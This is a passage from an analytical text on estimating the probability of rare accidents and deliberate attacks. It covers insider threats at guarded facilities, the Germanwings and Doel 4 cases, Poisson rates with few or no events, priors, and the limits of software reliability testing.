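Sagan's second reason is that people do less when they expect others to act. Experiments on bystanders since the 1960s support this, and it also happens in organisations. Before Major Nidal Hasan shot and killed thirteen people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009, two offices of an FBI-run task force knew that he had exchanged emails with a terrorist. Each office thought the other was monitoring his communications, and neither was. Their failures were therefore dependent, even though nobody had colluded.

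The third reason, which Sagan called overcompensation, is that people who feel well protected may take more risks. This is plausible, but of the three effects it has the least evidence among guards. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated all three and found that overcompensation did not reduce security by itself, though it left the system more exposed to infiltrators. In the simulation, officials hire guards whenever the public feels unsafe, but their capacity to supervise guards stays fixed. Security improves at first, then declines before it reaches the target, so officials hire still more guards. The decline depends on the assumption that supervision is fixed, so the simulation shows that Sagan's argument is coherent but not how often hiring backfires.

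### The defence of redundancy

Bunn, who later wrote the guides to insider threats with Sagan, replied that nobody had public data on how strong these effects are. In Sagan's example of shirking, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. A force of n guards, each with effectiveness e, has an overall effectiveness of 1 − (1 − e)^n. Bunn also started at 75 per cent but multiplied each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 for every guard added.

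| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | over 99% |

Bunn finds the multiplicative versions more plausible because many facilities employ large guard forces, and the people who run them evidently don't think six guards are useless. That seems right, although neither multiplier is based on measurements.

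All three columns rest on the assumption that guards fail independently once the size of the force is fixed, and they ignore the possibility that a guard is disloyal. If one disloyal guard could always defeat the force, and each guard were disloyal with probability 10^-3, the last column would peak at 98.9 per cent with seven or eight guards and fall to 97.9 per cent with twenty. The loss is small at that rate, but it would be about ten times larger if one guard in a hundred were disloyal.

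One disloyal guard is not always enough to defeat a guard force, however. Bunn compares a force of five with a force of twenty, each facing three attackers. If one of the five changes sides, the fight is four against four, but if one of the twenty does, it is nineteen against four. This advantage applies in an open fight, but having more guards does not reduce the damage if one of them secretly disables the alarm while the others are asleep. Bunn argues more convincingly that a larger force can provide enough people for a two-person rule, the most useful protection against insiders. Guards at some American plants also said that they would probably run from an attack because they expected to be outgunned, and they might stay if they had more colleagues.

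Bunn added that plants hiring in a hurry may shorten background checks, which raises p as well as n. Interviews with guards suggested that some American plants had done this after 2001. He also noted that mock attacks could show how a force's performance changes with its size, but guards who know they are in an exercise are less likely to shirk.

### Germanwings flight 9525

On 24 March 2015 the captain of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit, and about half a minute later the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend. The *Final Report* (2016) of the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, concludes that the co-pilot had waited until he was alone. He kept the door locked while people outside buzzed, called on the interphone, knocked, and finally struck it violently. Ten minutes after the descent began, the aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing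 all 150 people on board.

The door, which security rules required to withstand intruders, kept the captain from stopping the co-pilot on this flight. An analyst might have treated the door and the pilots as independent safeguards, because the door protects against hijackers and each pilot protects against the other. But the captain's chance of stopping the co-pilot depended mostly on which side of the door he was on, and the co-pilot could wait until the captain left the cockpit. According to BEA, the co-pilot had practised the autopilot settings on the previous flight, when he was also alone in the cockpit.

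Medical certification also depended on the co-pilot, because the system relied on pilots to report a decline in their own health between examinations. He had shown symptoms of a serious mental disorder for several months but did not report them, and the doctors who treated him did not inform the aviation authorities.

The investigators recommended no change to the cockpit door. FlightGlobal reports that they considered an attack from outside a greater risk than a repetition of this crash. A door that opens more easily for a captain might also open more easily for a hijacker, so the design depends on how often people attempt attacks from outside the cockpit and from within it.

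Three days after the crash, the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommended a two-person rule. EASA's *Summary of survey results SIB 2015 04* (2016) says the agency advised airlines to reassess the risks of pilots leaving the cockpit, then keep at least two people there at all times or take equivalent precautions. The second person could be a cabin crew member, who might at least open the door for the returning pilot.

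A rule requiring two people in the cockpit also adds a second potential attacker. Suppose that each crew member has the same small probability p of being disloyal, and that a disloyal person overcomes the other with probability s. The chance of a disaster is p with one person in the cockpit and about 2ps with two, so the rule helps only if s is below one half. Pilots may well be more dangerous than cabin crew because they know how to fly the aircraft, which would favour the rule.

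The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objected in *Minimum Occupancy of the Flight Deck* (2016) that the two-person rule had not come from a structured assessment of threats and risks, and that deliberate crashes were extremely rare. In July 2016, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, EASA revised its advice and let each airline decide after assessing its own risks. In a bulletin of 18 May, EASA (2026) again recommended two people at all times as the preferred approach because, it says, a pilot left alone might become incapacitated. Incapacitation is an accident, and its frequency is far easier to estimate than that of a deliberate crash, so the agency can now defend the rule without estimating how often pilots will crash deliberately.

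### The Doel 4 reactor

In August 2014 somebody drained the lubricant from the turbine of the Doel 4 reactor in Belgium, destroying the turbine at a cost of about $200 million. Bunn and Sagan attribute the act to an insider who did not intend to release radiation. As of 2018 investigators had not found the culprit, so we cannot tell whether one person acted or several. The case shows that p is above zero, but we cannot use it to estimate how often insiders collude.

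The inquiry drew attention to a former worker, Ilyass Boughalab, who had passed a security check in 2009 and had access to a vital area of the plant. He left in late 2012 to fight for terrorists in Syria, well before the sabotage. Bunn and Sagan say that after his check, he became radicalised within months. A value of p that an employer measures at hiring can therefore be out of date. Everyone at a plant also passes the same check, so its weaknesses apply to all of them.

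### Modelling the employee's decision

Adversarial risk analysis, which derives an attacker's choice from the defender's uncertainty about the attacker's aims and beliefs, can also describe an employee. Joshi, Rios and Rios (2019), in *Insider threat modeling*, represent the situation as a sequence:

1. The organisation adopts a preventive measure.
2. The employee sees it and chooses an attack, or chooses not to attack.
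3. The attack succeeds or fails, and the organisation identifies the attacker or doesn't.
4. The organisation decides how far to upgrade its defences.

The employee's payoff depends on the attack, its success, detection and the upgrade. The probability of each attack comes from 1,000 random draws of the employee's aims and beliefs, using the same method as the pumping-station example.

In their example, an organisation that holds data can add anomaly-detection software, train its staff in information security, or run random audits. The employee chooses between a small, a medium and a large attack. The table shows the probabilities the organisation guessed directly alongside those from the model, and the organisation's expected score for each measure (higher is better).

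| Measure | Small, medium, large: guessed | Small, medium, large: modelled | Score, guessed | Score, modelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | 80%, 15%, 5% | 7%, 9%, 84% | −9.9 | 8.8 |
| Training | 20%, 60%, 20% | 50%, 19%, 31% | −7.6 | −10.7 |
| Random audits | 50%, 40%, 10% | 20%, 10%, 70% | −56.8 | −48.2 |

Training looks better under the guesses and anomaly detection looks better under the model, so thinking through the employee's decision changes the choice of defence. All these numbers are invented for illustration, though, and the 84 per cent depends on strange inputs that would describe few real thieves. The simulated employee cares most about whether the organisation upgrades its defences, gains about as much from failure as from success if it doesn't, and expects it to do nothing after most failed attacks. With anomaly detection in place, a large attack is the most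 likely to fail, so the employee prefers it.

The organisation's scores also don't vary with the size of the attack. If a successful large attack scored more than about 60 points lower, on a scale from −100 to 100, anomaly detection would be the better choice under the direct guesses too.

A second version adds the organisation's culture, which may be good or not so good. In a good culture, colleagues are more likely to report suspicious behaviour and stop an attack before it begins. Joshi and colleagues assume that training leads to a good culture with probability 0.7. They assume lower probabilities for anomaly detection (0.5) and random audits (0.3) because employees dislike surveillance. Employee surveys could supply these probabilities, unlike most of the other figures. Training now ranks first, with a printed score of 14.4, compared with −7.2 for anomaly detection.

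Those scores don't follow from the stated inputs, which give −1.3 and −8.2. The order is the same, but the correction changes the overall ranking when they combine the two versions, weighting the first at 0.3 and the second at 0.7. They find that training is best overall, whereas the corrected scores put anomaly detection slightly ahead, at −3.1 against −4.1. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet developed a way to test how sensitive such results are to errors in the judgements about the attacker.

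The example gives the attacker no option of not attacking, so it cannot be used to estimate an attempt rate. The model also has only one attacker. Joshi and colleagues consider it reasonable to treat a team of insiders as a single player. This works once the team exists, but the chance that one employee recruits another must be estimated separately.

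## Estimating a rate from few or no events

A model of an attacker's choices can show which target the attacker would pick, but the attempt rate must come from another source, usually historical data. Analysts count past events and divide by the exposure, which is the amount of operation the count covers, measured for example in system-years (one system running for one year). For the worst events, the count is often zero or one.

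### When nothing has happened

The usual model for rare events is the Poisson distribution. It assumes that events occur independently of each other at a constant rate r. The probability of exactly x events in T system-years is then

P(x) = e^(−rT) × (rT)^x / x!,

where rT is the expected number of events. The probability of no events is e^(−rT).

Suppose a system has run for 100 years without an attack. If attacks came at a rate of 0.05 a year, the chance of no attacks in that time would be e^−5, or 0.7 per cent, so that rate is hard to believe. At 0.01 a year the chance would be 37 per cent, so the quiet century is no reason to reject that rate. By convention, the 95 per cent upper bound is the rate r at which a quiet period of T years would have a 5 per cent chance. Solving e^(−rT) = 0.05 gives rT ≈ 3, so the bound is about 3/T, which statisticians call the rule of three.

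A hundred years without an event therefore put an upper bound of 0.03 a year on the rate, and supporting a claim of 10^-4 a year takes about 30,000 such years. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) put the total operating experience of the world's power reactors at 20,551 reactor-years in January 2026. Even if no core had ever melted in that time, the upper bound on the melt rate would be about 1.5 × 10^-4 per reactor-year. As far as anyone knows, nobody has deliberately melted the core of a power reactor, so the same bound applies to deliberate melts. This bound is higher than the American safety goal for melts from all accidental causes.

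The bound is the highest rate that fits the record reasonably well, and the true rate may be far lower. But zero is a bad estimate too. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) gives the example of someone in 1864 forecasting how many American presidents would be killed in office over the next forty years. No president had yet been killed, so a forecast based only on history would have been zero. Assassins then killed three: Lincoln, Garfield and McKinley. The rule of three would have given a better forecast. The office had existed for 75 years, so the upper bound was 3/75, or 0.04 a year, which implies 1.6 expected deaths in forty years and a 22 per cent chance of three or more.

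### What the prior contributes

An analyst who needs a single estimate can combine the record with a prior. For Poisson events the convenient choice is a gamma distribution with parameters a and b, which works as if the analyst had already seen a events in b system-years. After x events in T further years, the mean estimate of the rate is

(a + x) / (b + T).

Two priors are meant to add as little information as possible. The uniform prior treats all rates as equally likely (a = 1, b = 0), and with no events its posterior mean is 1/T. The Jeffreys prior (a = 0.5, b = 0) gives 0.5/T, and has the advantage that the result does not depend on whether the analyst works with the rate or the average time between events. After 100 years without an event, the two means are 0.01 and 0.005 a year, a difference due entirely to the choice of prior.

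Informative priors differ by much more. Suppose one analyst expects an attack every ten years (a = 1, b = 10) and another expects one every 10,000 years (a = 1, b = 10,000). After 100 years without an attack, the first analyst's estimate is one attack in 110 years and the second's is one in 10,100. The estimates still differ by a factor of about 90, and would need about 9,900 more years without an attack to come within a factor of two. If someone reports an attack rate of 10^-4 a year for a system that has gone a century without an attack, nearly all of that figure came from the prior.

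The 1986 estimate of sabotage at American reactors counted SL-1 as a tenth of an event in 575 reactor-years, which gives a rate of 1.7 × 10^-4 per reactor-year. An analyst who believed that SL-1 was an accident would count zero events but would get a higher rate with either the Jeffreys prior (mean 8.7 × 10^-4) or the uniform prior (mean 1.7 × 10^-3). The upper bound for zero events is 5.2 × 10^-3.

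Priors matter less once there are events to count. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, took priors from two American risk assessments, one equivalent to one core melt per 3,500 reactor-years and the other to one per 10,000. Adding the ten core melts on their list gave estimates of 6.0 × 10^-4 and 4.3 × 10^-4 per reactor-year, which reduced the difference from a factor of three to a factor of 1.4.

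### What counts as one event

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to the meltdown of three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. An analyst can count this as one event or three. The Poisson model requires independent events, and the three meltdowns clearly weren't independent. If each reactor melted down independently at a rate of about 3 × 10^-4 a year, a given group of three would all melt down in the same year about once in 40 billion years.

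Escobar Rangel and Lévêque argue that the Fukushima meltdowns did not violate the model's assumption that events never happen simultaneously, since they occurred at slightly different times on the same day. They are right, but this does not show that the meltdowns were independent, because meltdowns a few hours apart can still share a cause. In their own data, they count Fukushima as a single event.

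The table shows the historical rate for three lists of accidents, using the IAEA's 20,551 reactor-years and assuming no further core melts since 2011. The middle list comes from *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2016), which includes only power reactors and leaves out experimental ones.

| Accidents included | Fukushima counted once | Fukushima counted three times |
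|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl and Fukushima only | 2 (one in 10,300) | 4 (one in 5,100) |
| Rose and Sweeting's list | 4 (one in 5,100) | 6 (one in 3,400) |
| Escobar Rangel and Lévêque's list | 10 (one in 2,100) | 12 (one in 1,700) |

The estimated rate depends more on which list of accidents is used than on how Fukushima is counted. The longest list includes little-known partial melts, such as two at Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980) and one at Greifswald in East Germany (1989).

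Whether to count Fukushima once or three times depends on the question. An insurer who pays for each ruined reactor needs the average number of meltdowns, so should count it three times. Someone estimating the chance of at least one accident should count it once. With 415 reactors in operation and Rose and Sweeting's list, that chance is about 55 per cent over ten years, whereas counting the three meltdowns as independent accidents would give 70 per cent. Confidence intervals should also be based on the number of independent accidents, because three meltdowns caused by one tsunami are not three separate pieces of evidence about the rate.

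On 11 September 2001 one group hijacked four aircraft. This counts as one event in estimating the attempt rate, because the group made one plan. The number of aircraft belongs in the factor for what happens given an attempt. An analyst who enters four hijackings into a Poisson model will overestimate the frequency of such plots fourfold and also conclude that four hijackings in one morning are practically impossible. The outcomes on the four aircraft were not independent either, because passengers on the last one learned by telephone what had happened to the others and fought back.

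### Estimates made after Fukushima

After the Fukushima accident in 2011, several people estimated the rate of reactor meltdowns by dividing the number of meltdowns by reactor-years of operation. Benjamin Dessus and Bernard Laponche did so in a French newspaper within three months. *Global risk of radioactive fallout after major nuclear reactor accidents* (Lelieveld, Kunkel and Lawrence, 2012) also used a rate obtained this way, and SciTechDaily describes the calculation. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* gives a later estimate.

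| Estimate | Accidents | Reactor-years | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dessus and Laponche | 4 | 14,000 | one in 3,500 |
| Lelieveld and colleagues | 4 | 14,500 | one in 3,625 |
| Rose and Sweeting | 4 | 14,766 | one in 3,700 |
| Escobar Rangel and Lévêque | 10 | 14,500 | one in 1,450 |
| Visualizing Energy | 10 | 19,000 | one in 1,900 |

The first three estimates agree closely, but only by coincidence. Dessus and Laponche, like Lelieveld and colleagues, counted Chernobyl once and Fukushima three times. Rose and Sweeting counted Fukushima once and added Three Mile Island and a 1967 accident near Dumfries in Scotland. Lelieveld and colleagues rounded their figure to one in 5,000 to avoid overstating the risk.

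Dessus and Laponche multiplied their accident rate by 143 European reactors and thirty years, got 1.22, and concluded that an accident in Europe was a certainty. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque call the method essentially flawed because a probability cannot exceed one. Treating 1.22 as the expected number of accidents fixes the mistake. The Poisson probability of at least one is then 1 − e^−1.22, or about 70 per cent. If Fukushima counts as one accident, the probability falls to 46 per cent. Both figures assume that European reactors are as dangerous as the world average since the 1950s, which is probably too pessimistic.

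Rose and Sweeting also calculated the uncertainty in a count of four accidents. Four or more would have had a 2.5 per cent chance if the expected number had been 1.09, and four or fewer would have had the same chance if it had been 10.24. The 95 per cent interval therefore runs from one melt in 13,548 reactor-years to one in 1,442, which excludes Rasmussen's estimate of one in 20,000. With reactor-years counted up to January 2026 and still four accidents, the interval would run from about one in 18,900 to one in 2,000, and his estimate would be only just outside it. This is a weak test of his work, because he had studied two American plants, and two of the four accidents happened in British and Soviet reactors of quite different designs.

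Whether history contradicts the calculated rates can depend on how we count Fukushima. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) reports three to five core-damage events, depending on the count, in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, where a rate of 10^-4 implies about one. If exactly one is expected, three or more will occur 8 per cent of the time, which is mildly surprising, and five or more will occur 0.4 per cent of the time. Most people would reject the calculated rate after five events, but that comparison is invalid here because the 0.4 per cent figure assumes independent events, and the three Fukushima meltdowns included in the count of five were not independent.

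Much lower calculated rates are harder to reconcile with past accidents. Bizet and Lévêque (2016), in *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents*, contrast a rate of 10^-4 per reactor-year from past events with 10^-6 from safety analysis. For 400 reactors, that means a major accident every 25 years or every 2,500 years. At 10^-6, the chance of two or more major accidents in 20,551 reactor-years would be about one in 5,000, yet Chernobyl and Fukushima both happened. The lower rate can't have been right for the whole fleet since the 1950s, though it may still be right for the newest plants.

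### What gets into the record

Accident records often exclude hostile acts by definition. Airline safety statistics commonly do, so a table of fatal accidents can omit the Germanwings crash, which was deliberate. This exclusion is reasonable for an engineer who wants to know how often engines fail. But it is a mistake to treat the table as a measure of the total risk of a crash, or to take the absence of deliberate events from it as evidence that there were none.

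Reporting also varies. Rose and Sweeting plotted each country's known nuclear incidents and accidents against its reactor-years. Countries other than the United States lay close to a straight line, which would predict about 15 American events, but the list had 54. Rose and Sweeting could not tell whether American reactors had more accidents or American regulators and journalists recorded a larger share of them. An attempt rate based on American records could be three or four times too high for the rest of the world, or a rate based on the rest of the world could be too low for every country.

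When people dispute whether an event was deliberate, one remedy is to weight it by the probability that somebody caused it on purpose. If investigators think each of ten unexplained fires has a 20 per cent chance of being arson, the expected number of arsons is two. The chance that there were none is 11 per cent, but only if the ten judgements are independent. If the fires look alike and happened in one town, there may be a 20 per cent chance that one arsonist set all ten and an 80 per cent chance that nobody set any. The expected number of arsons is still two, but there is at most one arsonist, and the number of attempts to count when estimating a rate depends on whether each fire was a separate decision.

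### The Sally Clark case

A cluster of events can look like evidence of intent. In November 1999 an English jury convicted Sally Clark of murdering her two infant sons, who had died in December 1996 and January 1998. The defence argued that both had died of sudden infant death syndrome, a natural death without an identified cause. The paediatrician Roy Meadow testified that the chance of two such deaths in an affluent family was one in 73 million, a figure he got by squaring the chance of a single death, about one in 8,500. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 2003.

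Squaring is correct only if the deaths are independent. Children in one family share genes and a home, so a first death may well raise the chance of a second. The Royal Statistical Society later stated that Meadow's figure had no statistical basis.

Even a correct figure would not have been the probability that Clark was innocent. Two natural deaths in one family are very rare, but so are two murders by a parent, and the jury had to compare the two:

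odds of murder = P(two murders) / P(two natural deaths).

Suppose, for illustration, that two infants are murdered in one family in 5 million. Meadow's figure of one in 73 million for two natural deaths then gives odds of about 15 to 1 in favour of murder. If the natural deaths are not independent, and a first raises the chance of a second to one in 100, two occur in one family in 850,000, and the odds reverse to about 6 to 1 in favour of innocence. Medical evidence about the deaths would then shift the odds one way or the other.

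Some clusters of child deaths are murders. An English court convicted Maxine Robinson in 1995 of killing two of her children, and she later admitted that she had also killed her first child in 1989. Doctors had recorded that death as natural, so the statistics on natural deaths included a murder. Records of equipment failures may likewise include undetected sabotage.

The same reversal can happen if investigators find that all four safeguards at the imaginary plant failed on one night. On the earlier figures, sabotage is about 3,000 times more likely than four independent faults. But if the safeguards share 5 per cent of their accidental failures, accidents that disable all four are about 17 times as frequent as sabotage, so the chance of sabotage is about 6 per cent. An investigator who ignored shared causes would look for a saboteur when the cause was probably bad maintenance.

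### Rates that change

Attackers change their plans when defences change, so a constant rate, which is a fair assumption for bearings that wear out, may not hold for attacks. The best-known evidence comes from American airports, where authorities installed metal detectors in 1973. According to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, William Landes found in 1978 that hijackings fell sharply in the three years after installation. *Testing a rational choice model*, a later study of hijackings, also found that new attempts became less likely when metal detectors and police at checkpoints made capture more certain.

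Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, studied what happened to other kinds of attack, using quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. Their vector autoregression predicts the number of attacks of each kind from recent numbers of every kind, so it can capture a fall in one kind leading to a rise in another. They added variables for the introduction of six policies. After the metal detectors arrived, hijackings and incidents involving diplomats decreased, but kidnappings, other hostage-takings and assassinations increased. The University of Alabama, where Enders later worked, describes the substitution into other complicated operations as one for one.

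Quarterly totals cannot show that the same groups switched from one method to another, and other things changed in the 1970s as well. Still, one would expect people who want hostages to switch methods when one is blocked, and this complicates base rates. If there were 20 hijackings and 10 kidnappings a year before a new defence, and 5 and 25 after it, averaging five years before the change with five years after would give 12.5 hijackings a year, which is wrong for both periods. The total would be 30 a year throughout. It may therefore be safer to estimate how often attackers attempt any comparable attack, and to work out separately which target they would choose.

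The rate of nuclear accidents may have changed too. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque fitted a model in which the melt rate falls steadily over time, and estimated a decline of about 11 per cent a year and a rate of 3.2 × 10^-5 per reactor-year for 2011. A constant rate fitted to the same ten melts was 6.7 × 10^-4, about twenty times higher. Later experience favours the decline, because reactors ran for roughly another 5,800 reactor-years between the end of 2011 and January 2026 without a melt. The constant rate implies about four melts over that period and only a 2 per cent chance of none, while the falling rate implies an 83 per cent chance of none even if it stopped falling in 2011. The decline may not continue at 11 per cent a year, and ten melts are probably too few to distinguish a steady decline from a single improvement after Chernobyl.

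Escobar Rangel and Lévêque preferred a third model, which gives less weight to older years. In this model, the Fukushima accident raised the estimated risk for the following year tenfold. In the model that assumes a constant rate, it raised the estimate by only 8 per cent, because one more accident made little difference to a fifty-year record.

Giving less weight to older years also weakens the evidence from a record with no events. If each year counts for 90 per cent as much as the year after it, even an infinitely long record amounts to only 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10 years of exposure. The rule of three then gives an upper bound no lower than 0.3 a year, however long the record is. An analyst who thinks attackers' behaviour changes this fast cannot also cite a century without events as evidence that the rate is as low as 10^-2 a year.

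Attacks can also provoke or inspire further attacks. The 2014 commentary cites research that models terrorism with self-exciting processes, in which each attack temporarily raises the rate of new ones. Attacks then come in bursts, so a rate averaged over many years will be too high for most weeks and much too low during a burst.

### Quiet years and patient attackers

The rule of three also assumes that anyone who intended to attack was about as likely to do so in the past as in the future. This assumption fails for an attacker who is waiting for a good opportunity.

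Suppose a manager thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the staff includes an insider who plans to sabotage the plant, and that such an insider would stay quiet for the first ten years with probability 0.9. After ten quiet years, the chance that the insider exists is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.091.

Ten years without an incident are good evidence against an impatient insider but barely reduce the probability of a patient one. In this example, the initial probability that an insider is present is 10 per cent. If the insider would have a 1 per cent chance of acting each year, ten quiet years reduce that probability only to 9.1 per cent. An insider with a 30 per cent chance of acting each year would have only a 0.028 probability of staying quiet for ten years, so the same record would reduce the probability from 10 per cent to 0.3 per cent.

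More quiet years lower the odds only slowly. If the patient insider also stays quiet through each later decade with probability 0.9, halving the odds takes more than six decades. Staff don't work that long, and an insider who is waiting for a promotion or a war may become more dangerous with time. A record of tests without failures has the same weakness if whoever is being tested can wait until the tests are over.

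### Accident precursors

When there are no accidents to count, analysts can count precursors, events in which some safeguards failed and the rest held. For each precursor they estimate the probability p that it would have become an accident, and then divide the sum of these probabilities by the exposure:

r ≈ (p_1 + p_2 + ... + p_n) / T.

Suppose that 1,000 system-years included 20 precursors that each had a 0.001 probability of leading to an accident, and one with a probability of 0.04. The probabilities sum to 0.06, so the estimated rate is 6 × 10^-5 a year. Without the precursors, a record of no accidents in 1,000 years would only bound the rate at 3 × 10^-3 a year. Including the precursors is a large gain, but two-thirds of the estimate comes from a single event. Analysts did this kind of calculation for the Browns Ferry fire, to estimate how close it came to melting the core, and their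 result changed fivefold when they assumed slower repairs.

Precursors are most useful if small events and large ones have the same causes. For reactors, the evidence on this is mixed. Rose and Sweeting found that the rate of all recorded incidents and accidents fell from 0.01 per reactor-year in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015), which measured accidents by their cost, also found that accidents above $20 million had become rarer since the 1970s. But the distribution of costs seems to have changed soon after Three Mile Island, so the largest accidents may not have declined in step with the rest. The paper put the chance of another accident as costly as Fukushima at 50 per cent within 50 years. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, a summary from the same research, lengthened the period to 60 to 150 years. For a fleet of about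 390 reactors, this implies a rate of roughly 1 to 3 × 10^-5 per reactor-year.

For deliberate failures, the obvious precursors are failed and interrupted attacks. They are worth counting because they are far more common than successful attacks and show that somebody was trying. But p, the probability that a precursor would have led to the full failure, is harder to estimate for attacks than for accidents. After an accidental precursor, p is the probability that the remaining safeguards would have failed by chance, which a fault tree can supply. After an attack, p depends on what the attackers wanted and could do next. Whoever destroyed the turbine at Doel 4 apparently did not intend to release radiation, so p for a release may have been close to zero, even though the person had got past the plant's security. The Triton intruders were discovered because they made a mistake. If they correct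 it, p will be much higher at the next plant, unless the operators have learned more from the incident than the intruders did.

A list of failed attacks is a biased sample. Guards catch clumsy attackers more easily than careful ones, and nobody records the people who looked at the defences and decided not to attack. An analyst who estimates the chance of success from the attackers on the list will probably set it too low.

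### Fitting the tail

The other way to estimate a rate from few or no events is to look at smaller events of the same kind, measure how quickly they become rarer as size increases, and extrapolate to larger ones. Hydrologists do this for floods. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) applies the method to terrorism, to estimate how likely it was that an attack as deadly as the one on New York in 2001 would happen somewhere in the world between 1968 and 2007.

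Clauset and Woodard's database had 13,274 deadly attacks. It recorded the September 11 attacks on New York as one event with 2,749 deaths, almost six times as many as the next largest. If it had listed each aircraft separately, no event would have reached that size, so here too the result depends on what counts as one event. Clauset and Woodard removed the event before fitting their models so that it could not influence the estimate of its own probability.

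About 8 per cent of attacks killed ten or more people, which makes roughly 1,100. Above that threshold the numbers fit a power law, in which the share of these attacks that kill at least x people is about

(x / 10)^−1.4.

For x = 2,749 this is one in 2,600. With 1,100 chances, the expected number of such attacks is about 0.42, and the probability of at least one is about 34 per cent. In their full procedure, Clauset and Woodard drew 10,000 random samples from the recorded attacks, refitted the curve to each one and averaged the resulting probabilities. Refitting shows how much the answer depends on the few large attacks that happened to be in the record. They also tried two other curves that fit the data about equally well.

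| Curve | Probability of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, threshold chosen from the data | 35% | 18–67% |
| Power law, threshold of ten deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

We can't tell from the data which curve is right, because the curves differ most at sizes where there are hardly any attacks. The estimate also depends on other choices. When Clauset and Woodard fitted separate curves for different weapons and combined them, they got 56 per cent, well outside the range of 11 to 35 per cent in their summary. Their main conclusion still holds, because none of the estimates is close to zero. They also found a similar probability using only attacks up to 1998. I think the best argument for the method is that a statistician could have used it before 2001 to say that an attack of this size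 was quite possible, even though none had happened yet.

For the decade from 2012 to 2021, Clauset and Woodard forecast a 19 to 46 per cent chance of an attack of this size, depending on the curve, if deadly attacks continued at about 2,000 a year. The range was 4 to 12 per cent with 400 attacks a year and 64 to 94 per cent with 10,000. The number of attacks therefore matters even more than the choice of curve, and the method does not predict that number. No attack of this size occurred in the decade. At 2,000 attacks a year, the probability of this outcome was 81 per cent under the log-normal curve and 54 per cent under the power law, so it favours the log-normal by only 1.5 to 1.

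The procedure treats the size of each attack as an independent draw from a fixed distribution. Clauset and Woodard defend this assumption for attacks worldwide over several decades, but say it would be foolish to believe it at a finer scale. They also note that their data contain only attacks that got past the defences of the time, so the estimates assume similar defences in future.

An operator who wants a figure for one plant has to divide the worldwide rate among the possible targets. A 30 per cent chance of at least one attack worldwide in forty years corresponds to about 0.009 attacks a year. If there are 10,000 comparable targets and attackers pick among them at random, the rate for each is 9 × 10^-7 a year. If attackers seriously consider only 100 of them, including this plant, its rate is 9 × 10^-5 a year. Both figures use the same tail of the distribution, so the hundredfold difference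 comes from a judgement about which targets attackers want.

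## What testing can show about a very small probability

The historical record is fixed, but operators can gather more evidence by running a system and watching for failures. They can run many copies at once, run them faster than real time and choose the conditions. By the rule of three, supporting a failure rate of 10^-9 an hour takes about three billion hours without a failure. Most of the debate over how to reduce the hours required concerns software.

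### Testing for one failure in a billion

Software doesn't wear out. A program gives either a right or a wrong answer to a given input, and its failures look random because nobody knows which inputs will arrive. If each input causes a failure with probability p and K inputs arrive every hour, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is

1 − (1 − p)^(Kt), or about Ktp when this is small.

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) considers a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must not exceed 10^-9. This implies a mean time to failure of about 10^10 hours, or 1.14 million years. Testing several copies at once would shorten the test, but ten copies would still take about 114,000 years on average to produce one failure, and 10,000 copies would take 114 years. Butler and Finelli thought budgets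 would rarely allow more than ten copies of an expensive fault-tolerant system.

Even 114 years of testing would not support the claim. If 10,000 copies ran that long without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the probability of failure would be 3 × 10^-9 per mission, and lowering it to 10^-9 would take about 340 years.

Aircraft with flight-control software fly every day under a requirement of 10^-9 failures an hour. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood (2000) explained that the aviation industry's guidelines set no numerical target for software errors because their drafters trusted no available method of estimating such small probabilities. The guidelines recommend development practices instead. Littlewood accepted that good practice is necessary but knew of no evidence that it is sufficient. Some aircraft have built up safety records in service that support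 the claims made beforehand, so very high reliability is achievable, but it is difficult to demonstrate before the first flight.

### Predicting from the bugs already fixed

Developers usually test a program until it fails, fix the bug, and start again. A reliability-growth model fits a curve to the improvement in reliability and extrapolates it to the latest version, so that version needs less testing.

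Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08 per cent after the sixth. On the fitted curve, each fix cut the failure probability to about a quarter of its previous value. At ten inputs a second, a ten-hour mission has 360,000 inputs, so a target of 10^-9 per mission is 2.8 × 10^-15 per input. The curve reaches that after 23 fixes.

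But nobody can fix the 23rd bug until it appears. According to the curve, it affects about one input in 10^14, so finding it at ten inputs a second would take 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The model saves little time because the last bug is only a few times more frequent than the failures the target allows. For the first program, the model shortens testing by a factor of about three, and only if the curve, which was fitted to six fixes, holds for seventeen more.

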